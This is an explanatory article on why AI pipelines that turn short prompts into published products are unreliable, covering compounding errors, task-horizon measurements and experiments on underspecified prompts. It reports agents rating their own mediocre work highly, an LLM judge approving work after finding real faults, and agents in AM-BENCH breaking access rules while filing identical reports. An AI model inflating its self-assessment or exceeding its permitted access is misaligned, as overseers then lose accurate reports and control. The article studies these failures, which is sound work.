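# Why AI pipelines that turn a short prompt into a published product are often unreliable

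## How a short prompt becomes a published product

A prompt-to-product pipeline is a chain of AI software that turns a request of a sentence or two into something the public can open, such as an app, website, research paper, report or article. The software interprets the request, plans the work, makes the parts, assembles them and puts the result online, with little or no human review. The products are often wrong, incomplete or different from what the person wanted. The usual explanations are that small errors accumulate over many steps, a short request leaves most requirements unstated, the checks inside the chain are weak, and public demonstrations show the systems at their best.

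Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, reviewed 259 works available by 20 August 2026, of which 230 describe systems and 29 describe benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems). They sort the products into six families: text, flat images (charts, posters, slides), audio, video, three-dimensional objects and scenes, and "behavioral" products that respond to input, such as websites, games and simulations. They include a system only if what it observes partway through can change its later work. The survey therefore excludes a script that drafts an article, adds a picture and posts it regardless of how the draft turns out, although such a script is also a prompt-to-product pipeline.

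### Models, agents and harnesses

The pipeline is built around a language model, a program that takes in text (often images too) and produces text. Its context is everything it receives for one call, including standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier work. If the context leaves something out, the model has to guess it or do without. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that other software carries out as a command, for instance to search the web, save a file or run a program. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools and reading the results until it ends the loop.

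The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the context, runs the tools and decides when the model continues. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four parts: the loop, the tool interface, context management, and controls such as limits and checks. All four operate during the task. An *evaluation* harness is different software that runs tests on agents and grades the results.

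*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one agent loop. The harness sets the instructions and the list of tools, assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the model's output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. If the context has grown past a threshold, the harness compresses it. The cycle repeats until the model delivers a result instead of calling another tool.

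A run therefore counts as "finished" when the model delivers a product or the harness reaches its limit on time, money or rounds. Neither event shows that the product is correct. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. Its last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A model can also stop early for reasons unrelated to the task. In a 2026 account of its work on long-running agents, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up prematurely as it neared what it treated as the limit of its context, and that this behaviour had largely disappeared in the later Opus 4.5.

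*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) points out that changing the harness can improve results even when the model stays the same. In an example from Anthropic, an engineer used one sentence to request a program for making retro video games, and ran it on Opus 4.5 twice, once with a single agent and once with a three-agent harness. The single agent's program opened and looked about right, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a game that the engineer could play, but it cost more than twenty times as much. This was one prompt, judged by the person who built the harness, so it shows that a different harness can help but is weak evidence of how much it usually helps.

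### An invented example

The following request is invented: "Make a website comparing the five cheapest home batteries sold in Ireland, and publish it." (A home battery stores electricity, for instance from solar panels, for later use in the house.)

The prompt is heavily underspecified, meaning that it omits requirements or leaves them ambiguous, even though most people would find it clear. The specification is everything the product must satisfy, whether or not the user wrote it down, and the system has to supply the parts that the prompt doesn't.

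- Facts to find: which batteries are on sale and from whom; the current price of each, and the date on which that price held; how much electricity each one stores; the length and terms of its warranty; what other equipment it needs in order to work.
- Choices to make: whether "cheapest" means the price of the box, the price after installation, or the price per unit of storage; whether prices include tax and subsidies; whether "Ireland" means the Republic or the whole island, which has two currencies; how small a battery can be and still count as a home battery; whether an out-of-stock model counts as "sold"; who the reader is; what the page looks like, where it lives and who keeps it up to date.
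- Checks to carry out: that every figure matches the seller's page; that the five prices cover the same things; that no sixth battery is cheaper; that the links and the sorting work, on a phone as well; that someone has agreed to put their name to the page.

### From request to publication

The pipeline first has to interpret the prompt. A web designer would probably ask a human client whether the price should include installation, but an unattended pipeline picks an interpretation and continues. In Anthropic's three-agent harness, a "planner" agent expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It turned the sentence about retro games into sixteen features, including sound effects, shareable links and an AI-assisted level designer, none of which the sentence mentions. The engineer had told the planner to be ambitious. Without the planner, the building agent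 attempted less and produced a program with fewer features. The scope of the product therefore depended heavily on a design decision in the harness that an ordinary user would never see.

Software engineers call the missing conversation with the client requirements validation. O'Reilly's *4.5 Requirements validation* defines it as checking that the requirements describe the system the customer really wants. The textbook extract says that fixing a mistake in the requirements usually costs much more than fixing one in the design or code, because engineers must then change the design and code too and test everything again. If the battery site ranks products by the price of the battery alone but the client meant the installed price, fixing the mistake requires new research, a new ranking and possibly five different batteries.

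The plan sets the parts, their order and how much effort each one gets. For the battery site, that includes how many sellers to look at before choosing five products. An editor who saw the plan might ask why it covers online shops but not installers. Anthropic kept its planner away from fine technical detail out of concern that a mistake in those details would spread to everything built on them.

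Then the agent produces the parts. It searches, opens pages, copies figures, and writes text and code. Each of these is a step, an action whose output later work relies on. Suppose the agent takes one price from an old page. The price goes into a table, which determines the ranking reported in the opening sentence. A careful researcher would notice the date on the page and write the source next to the number. That note is provenance, the record of which source or run a statement or number came from. Without it, a reviewer who doubts the price has to repeat the research.

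Joining the parts can create faults that none of the parts has on its own. If one agent collects prices with tax and another collects them without it, both lists are accurate but the combined ranking is wrong. Wang and colleagues write that dividing up the work makes each piece simpler, but pieces that succeed separately can fail together if a shared constraint gets lost along the way or nobody is responsible for consistency between them. In a publishing house, a production editor reads the assembled whole. In the single-agent game program, the connection between the characters and the code that ran the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was.

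Much depends on whether a failure becomes visible while it can still be corrected, and Wang and colleagues compare their six families on this point. Inspection exposes many faults in text and images, but some of the worst faults in audio, video and software appear only when the product is played or run. Later observations cover more but point less precisely to the cause, so the only available repair may be to regenerate a large part of the product. Wang and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern across the literature and do not rank the families by difficulty. On the battery site, a reader could spot a misspelt heading, and a user would discover a dead sorting button at the first click. A wrong price could go unnoticed, before and after publication, until someone compared it with the seller's page. The missing sixth battery would be even harder to notice, because checking the five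 listed batteries would not reveal it.

The next stage is the self-check, in which the system reviews the product it made. Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently even when a human would call it mediocre. It therefore gave the job to a separate "evaluator" agent, which clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stretch of building, the evaluator and the building agent agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. For the level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. A list of criteria like this is called a rubric, and a language model that grades another system's output is called an LLM judge. Early versions of the judge identified real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable, and it still missed some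 bugs. With the newer Opus 4.6, easier work no longer needed the evaluator, but it still caught failures in harder jobs, including a music program whose record button switched on and off without recording anything.

Researchers who test pipelines from outside also use rubrics and LLM judges, along with automatic tests and human graders. Anthropic notes in its testing guide that automatic tests can reject valid solutions that do not match the expected pattern, and that LLM judges vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Wang and colleagues add that a judge provides little independent evidence if it shares the preferences or blind spots of the model that made the product.

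The self-check has another limit, which better judges alone would not remove. In the three-agent harness, the evaluator compared the program with a specification that the planner had written. If the planner misreads "cheapest", a battery site that follows the misreading perfectly will pass. Human reviewers at GOV.UK, the British government's website, were instead expected to check an update against the request. *Editorial reviews and mainstream content* (2013), a post from the site's early years, lists this check first among the seven parts of the reviewer's role.

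In a pipeline, publishing is technically one more tool call. At GOV.UK, according to *Talk more, queue less* (2017), a second person had to look at all new content, and the author could not press the publish button. The reason given is that someone who has spent a long time writing a page finds it hard to imagine reading it for the first time. Under the Scottish Government's *Reviewing and fact checking*, a colleague reads the draft first so that the fact checker sees something close to complete. The guidance also lists the effects of wrong or outdated information on readers, from confusion and wasted time to the loss of benefits. These are the habits of organisations with editorial staff. Plenty of people publish their own websites without showing them to anyone, and for them a pipeline removes no editor, though it does remove an author who would at least have seen the sellers' pages.

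### Three meanings of "unreliable"

A pipeline can be unreliable in different ways. The content may be wrong, as when the site lists a battery at a price that no seller charges. Or the content may be accurate but the product may not be what the client wanted, as when the client hoped to run a house through the evening and all five batteries are small portable units. Fact-checking will catch the wrong price but not the unsuitable batteries, because every statement about them is true.

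The remaining meaning concerns repetition. The same prompt gives a good site on Monday and a bad one on Thursday, because model outputs vary between runs. Anthropic distinguishes two ways of counting this. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a system that succeeds 75% of the time, with independent attempts, three tries give

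- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

The first number applies to someone who can run the prompt three times and keep the best site, and the second applies to someone who needs three sites and will publish each one without checking it.

An average success rate doesn't show this variation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the other half scores 1. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. Both are 50% accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to give the first one. An agent that always fails at every task also scores 1, so the score means little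 without the accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues define reliability to include consistency, robustness (whether performance holds up when a request is reworded or a tool malfunctions), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much damage its failures do). They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. However, part of their consistency score measures whether an agent takes the same route and uses the same resources each time. A pipeline that built an equally good battery site in a different way every day would lose points, even though the person who ordered it would have no reason to care.

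## Theory: how small errors multiply over many steps

Suppose that the battery website takes 20 steps and that the agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If the site is correct only when all 20 steps are correct, the chance of a correct site is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agent makes an average of one mistake per site. In general, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ.

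Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the longest job that an agent can finish with a required success rate s:

- n = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the horizon length. The table shows the results of both formulas for four step accuracies, with lengths rounded to whole steps.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
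|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% | 138 steps | 21 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and so roughly doubles the length of job the agent can complete, though a test made of single questions would barely show the difference. When step accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the horizon is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. At lower accuracy the gains are small, and going from 80% to 90% adds only three or four steps to the 50% horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress on short tests can slow while the length of work that models can complete grows fast.

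For a pipeline that publishes without review, the 90% column matters more than the 50% column. An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 69-step task half the time, but a task can have at most 10 steps for the agent to complete it 90% of the time.

### Four assumptions

The formula assumes that the product needs every step to succeed, that all steps have the same success rate, that errors occur independently, and that nobody repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe constant accuracy, independent errors and the lack of self-correction as simplifications that help intuition. In their experiments, step accuracy fell as a run went on, partly because the models were building on their earlier mistakes.

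The battery site would break all four assumptions, which can raise or lower the chance of a correct site. Some steps can fail harmlessly, such as a second look-up of a price that the agent already had. If five of the 20 steps are like that, only 15 have to succeed, and the chance of a correct site rises from 36% to 46%. Unequal success rates lower the chance, even if the average stays at 95%. If 19 steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 19% of the time, the chance of a correct site is only 16%. Deciding what the client meant by "cheapest" might be such a weak step, and it would not be visible in the average step accuracy.

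Repair can make a much larger difference. If a check after each step catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the success rate of the step rises from p to

- p + (1 − p)c

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a check that repairs half of the errors at each step raises that rate to 97.5% and the success rate of a 20-step job from 36% to 60%. A check that repairs nine in ten errors raises the job's success rate to 90%.

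The share c counts only errors that are both detected and repaired. Anthropic's early evaluator agent, which identified real faults and then approved the work anyway, would have had a low c however many faults it found. The check also has to come before later steps use the faulty output. If the agent discovers a wrong price after it has ranked the batteries and written the opening sentence, it has to fix the ranking and the sentence as well as the price.

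The repair formula also assumes that checking never introduces errors. If the check repairs half of the errors but also spoils 2% of the correct steps, each step succeeds 95.6% of the time and the whole job succeeds 41% of the time, so most of the gain from checking disappears.

### Ord's half-life

Applying any of this to a real pipeline requires a count of steps, and steps have no natural size. Copying a price from a web page could count as one step or as five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the count by measuring the length of a task as the time a human would need for it. He assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of that human time, early or late. Success then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope, and each agent has a half-life h, the length of task at which it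 succeeds half the time. For a task of length t,

- chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the pⁿ formula again, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord took his data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR summarises an agent's results as a time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) corrects the misreading that the horizon is how long the agent can work on its own.

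If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR estimated horizons of 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. But METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so the ratios are 0.17 to 0.25, all below the predicted 0.32. In a March 2026 note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of the newer Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, a ratio of about 0.1.

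Taken at face value, a ratio this low means that the agent fails more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than it would if the hazard were constant. The risk of failure would then fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) reached this conclusion by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose parameter k describes how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and for humans.

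Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant hazard rate. He put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons.

The human results had already looked different in 2025. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have had a 0.4% chance on twelve-hour tasks, which last eight half-lives, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the graph mixes people of different ability, which would make the success rate fall more slowly with task length even if each person had a constant hazard.

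### Uneven tasks

The same problem arises with tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half the tasks in a test are easy for the agent and half are hard. The agent's hazard is constant on both kinds, with a half-life of 16 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones. Averaged over the whole test, it succeeds 80% of the time on 40-minute tasks and 50% of the time on three-hour tasks. The ratio of those lengths is 0.22, well below 0.32, although the risk never changes within any task. The hard tasks lower the success rate at short lengths, and the easy tasks account for most of the successes at long lengths.

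METR's tasks are uneven in this way. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its GPT-5 agent had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On a particular job of that length, the agent will therefore often succeed every time or fail every time, rather than about half the time, and a user can't tell from the horizon which to expect.

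In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves this more generally. If METR's fitted curve puts the 80% horizon at most a quarter of the way to the 50% horizon, the curve can be reproduced exactly by some mixture of tasks in which the risk of failure stays constant within each task, and also by some mixture in which it rises within every task. We therefore can't conclude from the low ratio or Hamilton's values of k that the risk falls within tasks.

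Repeated runs of the same task give some evidence of whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is the same at every moment (a constant hazard), an AI system is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. If double successes are more common than that, the second hour of the longer task is riskier than the first.

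Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of falling risk. Comparisons between runs from different batches suggested rising risk for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data, but for only three of five in the newer data. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed a human, the evidence for rising risk disappeared for all ten of the strongest models. The test also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. Ord's February 2026 correction therefore looks premature, but Zhao's results depend too heavily on assumptions to support the opposite conclusion.

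### Two horizons from one curve

METR does not measure the 50% and 80% horizons separately. For each agent it fits one curve,

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio between the horizons is just the steepness in another form, and results at any length can change it.

Failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizons. METR's formula allows almost no failures on short tasks, so failures there flatten the fitted curve. As a test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to at least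 0.22. Much of the apparent conflict with Ord's 0.32 therefore came from failures on these short tasks.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Still, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. METR has since warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and some of its 2026 figures are disputed.

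The uncertainty is much greater at the success rates that unattended publication would require. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant hazard, but about 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with k at 0.6. Ord notes that METR's curve and the Weibull differ by a factor of 20 in their 99% horizons, while Hamilton found that the two curves fit the existing data about equally well. In its 2025 paper, METR declined to give a confident figure even for the 95% horizon. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

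### Tests that vary the length of the work

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks equally between four lengths, from under five minutes of human time to over two hours. The web research includes comparisons of several products, much like the battery site. Ten openly available models attempted every task three times with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rates were:

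- short tasks (up to 5 minutes): 76.3%
- medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes): 59.8%
- long tasks (30 minutes to 2 hours): 50.5%
- very long tasks (2 hours or more): 52.1%

All ten models did worse on very long tasks than on short ones, but the decline was not steady. Llama 3.3 70B completed 75% of short tasks, 37% of long ones and 55% of very long ones. The three strongest models still completed about 80% or more of the very long tasks.

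How much performance fell on longer tasks depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest tasks, web research from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues give the plausible explanation that tasks of the same length for a person can require different numbers of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes as long needs 15 to 25. Human time was therefore a poor measure of the number of steps, which also makes the half-life a weaker guide to pipelines that do different kinds of work.

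Khanal and colleagues claim that success fell faster than pⁿ predicts, but eight of their ten models did better on long tasks than their own calculation predicts. The calculation treats a long task as four short ones. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which scored 76% on short tasks and 22% on long ones, where the calculation predicts 33%. The factor of four is also doubtful, since the long tasks take a person at least six times as long as the short ones. The harness also cut off every run at a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of text, and long tasks are more likely to reach those limits.

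Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the number of steps directly. Nine models worked on artificial tasks such as keeping account balances through a series of operations, applying edits to a string of letters, and following a hidden chain in which each link reveals the next. A program could check the answer at every point, so no LLM judge was needed. Across 36 combinations of model and task, a curve of the form pⁿ fitted the success rate best in 28. In most of the others, success stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. On the hidden chain, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, and none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16.

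Mittal also tested the rival explanation that agents fail because their context grows too long. Shortening the context without changing the number of steps made the decline steeper, which suggests that context length was not the main cause. But shortening the context also removed some of the agent's earlier work, which could itself have hurt performance.

Within long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The drop conflicts with a constant p, although pⁿ was usually the best of the three curves Mittal compared. The drop also does not prove that agents grow more error-prone, because if one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, measured accuracy will fall even when the chance of a new mistake stays the same. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by judging each update against the model's own previous answer, even if that answer was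 wrong.

Mittal's study has other weaknesses. Several of the models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026. The success rates on the hidden chain are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 attempts at each length. The paper's projections to real benchmarks are best ignored because they do not follow from its own formula. With its average step reliability of 0.61, eight steps would succeed about 2% of the time, but the paper gives 42%. The measured results are still useful evidence about artificial chains of dependent steps.

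### When errors are not independent

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple baseline to compare real results against. The survey reports several departures from this baseline, including runs that show signs of trouble before they fail and failures that cluster at one stage of the work. In Vending-Bench, a very long test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The survey concludes that runs tend to be either good or disastrous, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which a run will be.

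Correlated errors produce that division. Suppose that in half of its runs the agent understands the battery request and makes no mistakes, and in the other half it misunderstands something and gets each step right only 90% of the time. Average step accuracy is still 95%, but the chance of a flawless 20-step run is 56%, compared with 36% for independent errors, because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. For a 100-step run, the chances are 50% and 0.6%. Failed 20-step runs also contain more mistakes, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.6 for independent errors.

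Correlation can therefore make pⁿ underestimate how often a pipeline succeeds. Khanal and colleagues attribute success rates below pⁿ to persistent errors, but under that formula one unrepaired mistake already fails the run, so further mistakes cannot lower the success rate. The rate can fall below pⁿ only if, in longer jobs, first mistakes become more likely or repairs less likely.

Correlation also makes checks and repeat runs less effective. Two checks that each catch half of the errors will together catch three quarters of them if their misses are independent, but only half if both miss the same ones. A second check by the same language model may miss mostly the same errors as the first. Running the whole pipeline again helps with errors that vary from run to run, but the GPT-5 agent failed every attempt at about a third of METR's two-hour tasks, and another attempt at those would probably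 have failed too.

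## Experiments on what a short prompt leaves out

The pⁿ formula assumes that each step has a right answer and that the agent is working towards it. With a short prompt, the agent has to guess part of the specification. If it guesses wrong, it will produce the wrong product even if it carries out every step flawlessly.

Suppose that the client who ordered the battery website has six requirements that the prompt doesn't mention:

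- the prices include installation
- the prices include tax but leave out subsidies
- every battery is on sale in the Republic of Ireland
- every battery can run a house through an evening
- every battery is in stock
- the comparison works on a phone

If the agent guesses each of these correctly 85% of the time, and the guesses are independent, it gets all six right about 38% of the time (0.85⁶). If it must also complete 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance of a site that is both free of mistakes and what the client wanted is about 14%. Perfect execution would raise that to 38% at most.

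The guesses are probably not independent. An agent that assumes the reader is a homeowner will tend to get both the installation and the size right, while one that assumes a camper will tend to get both wrong. If the six requirements came in three such pairs, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.85³, or 61%.

### Guessing unstated requirements

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet requirements that nobody stated. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task and left out the rest. A script or an LLM judge then checked the outputs against all 20. The LLM judges agreed with human graders 95.6% of the time.

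On average, the models met a requirement 22.6% less often when the prompt did not state it. Yet in 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They reached that level for 70.7% of formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 22.9% of requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. An agent building the battery site would therefore probably produce a readable table without being told to, but it would be more likely to leave out a warning that one of the batteries needs equipment the buyer may not own.

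Accuracy on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as accuracy on stated ones. When a company updated its model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One update in 2024 made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write skimmable text. A model update can therefore change the kind of website a pipeline produces even though the user has changed nothing.

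Models are less likely to meet each requirement when the prompt states many at once. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated only that one. When the prompt stated 19, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 70B averaged 79.7%. If a model met each requirement 85% of the time and its misses were independent, an output would meet all 19 only about 5% of the time. People also seem to be poor judges of which requirements to state. Of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from prompts already in use, the models met 65.2% even when the prompt left them out.

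These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they wrote single answers instead of working through many steps. The exact percentages are probably out of date, but later experiments with agents found larger losses.

### Missing goals, context and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, started with 48 office and computing tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio and repairing software. They wrote seven versions of each. One version gives the agent a complete brief, and the other six make one kind of information ambiguous or remove it:

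- the goal, meaning what the agent should deliver and what counts as finished
- the context, meaning which files, sources and tools it should use
- the constraints, meaning what it may open or change and what needs approval

In the battery example, a client who asks for "something about home batteries" leaves the goal ambiguous. If the client doesn't say which sellers count, the prompt lacks context. If the client expects to approve the site before it goes online but doesn't say so, the prompt lacks a constraint.

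Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues graded every run against the complete brief, even if the agent had seen only part of it. A run counts as complete if it produced the required output and took the required steps, as compliant if it broke none of the constraints, and as successful if it was both.

| Version of the brief | Complete | Compliant | Successful | Agent asked a question |
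|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. Most of these runs broke no rules but did not deliver what the full brief required. Some of the briefs made that almost inevitable. In one task, the full brief is to report the number of lines in a file, but the version with a missing goal gives only the file's location and a list of prohibitions.

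The ambiguous version of the same task asks the agent to pick "a suitable summary" of the file, which is closer to an ordinary short prompt. An agent that wrote a sensible summary would still fail, because the grader checked for a line count. The low scores measure how often agents matched one particular intention, and some failed runs may have produced something another user would have liked.

When the context was unclear, agents used 62% more tokens (the units of text that models read and write) than with a full brief, but completed far fewer tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. Searching can find more sources, but it can't show which one the user had in mind.

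Unclear constraints had almost the opposite effect from unclear goals. Completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance fell by 73.0. When the constraints were missing, 77.5% of runs completed the task, and every one of those broke a rule. A reviewer who sees only the finished product may be unable to detect such violations. On one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro broke the access rules in five of twelve runs, yet all twelve reports were identical, character for character.

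However, the 73-point fall overstates the effect of leaving a rule out. In the meeting-scheduling task, the full brief forbids the agent to open certain protected files. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and also encourages the agent to use any "readiness or validation material" that looks useful, which is the material the ban had protected. An agent that followed this instruction broke a rule it had never seen, and a human assistant might well have done the same. The ambiguous version keeps a ban on clearly secret material but describes the protected files as part of the submission process. The experiment shows that agents often fail to infer a limit when a tool's description encourages them to cross it. It is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary omission leads to a violation.

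Two features of the set-up also affect the completion scores. First, the harness stopped any run that reached 300 seconds, which cut off between 4% and 10% of runs depending on the version. Leaving those runs out hardly changes the results, but tasks that fit into five minutes are much smaller than researching and building a website. Second, nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run in which the agent stopped to ask what the user wanted counted as incomplete, even if asking was sensible. Agents asked in almost a third of the runs with missing goals, so reasonable caution explains some of the lost completion there. They asked in only 13.2% of runs with ambiguous goals, so caution explains much less of that loss.

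Unclear goals also made results less repeatable. With a full brief, 85% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three runs, and 67% succeeded all three times. With an ambiguous goal, the figures were 40% and 11%. A vague prompt that has produced a good product once therefore can't be relied on to do so again.

The models' ranking also changed: GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84% of runs with a full brief and GLM-5.3 in 69%, but across the six incomplete versions GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17% and GLM-5.3 averaged 24%. Someone who chose between them using a benchmark with complete instructions would pick the model that did worse with incomplete ones.

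### Research reports that answer another question

Huang and colleagues chose what to remove from each brief. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead began by observing what people leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to DR Tulu, an agent that searches for sources and writes a report with citations. If a report did not meet their expectations, they rewrote the question and tried again until one did.

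The experiment produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 pairs, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those first questions, 45% lacked scope (such as the period, place or population), 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer (such as which criteria to compare). Some lacked more than one. Three people are too few for these percentages to describe users in general, and researchers may well write more exact questions than most people.

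Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three research benchmarks. They gave the full and shortened questions to three agents, and an LLM judge graded every report against the original question. Removing all three kinds of detail reduced the share of the rubric that the reports covered by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. On one benchmark, DR Tulu's coverage fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Removing only the scope lowered it to 0.62, and only replacing technical terms with general words lowered it to 0.57. Removing only the preferences usually had a smaller effect.

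The largest drops come from questions vaguer than most real ones. Only 21% of the 176 real first questions lacked more than one kind of detail, whereas the shortest versions in the experiment left out every kind the full question contained. The drops after a single omission are therefore a better guide to ordinary use.

Wen and colleagues also measured the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were attached to. They found no significant change with shorter questions in either of the two agents they could test. For GPT-5.4 with search tools, the share was 71% with the full questions and 69% with the shortest ones. For DR Tulu, it was about 50% with both.

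A report can therefore be well sourced and still answer the wrong question. One of the original questions was about treating bleeding after a tonsil operation with an inhaled drug. When the prompt omitted the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

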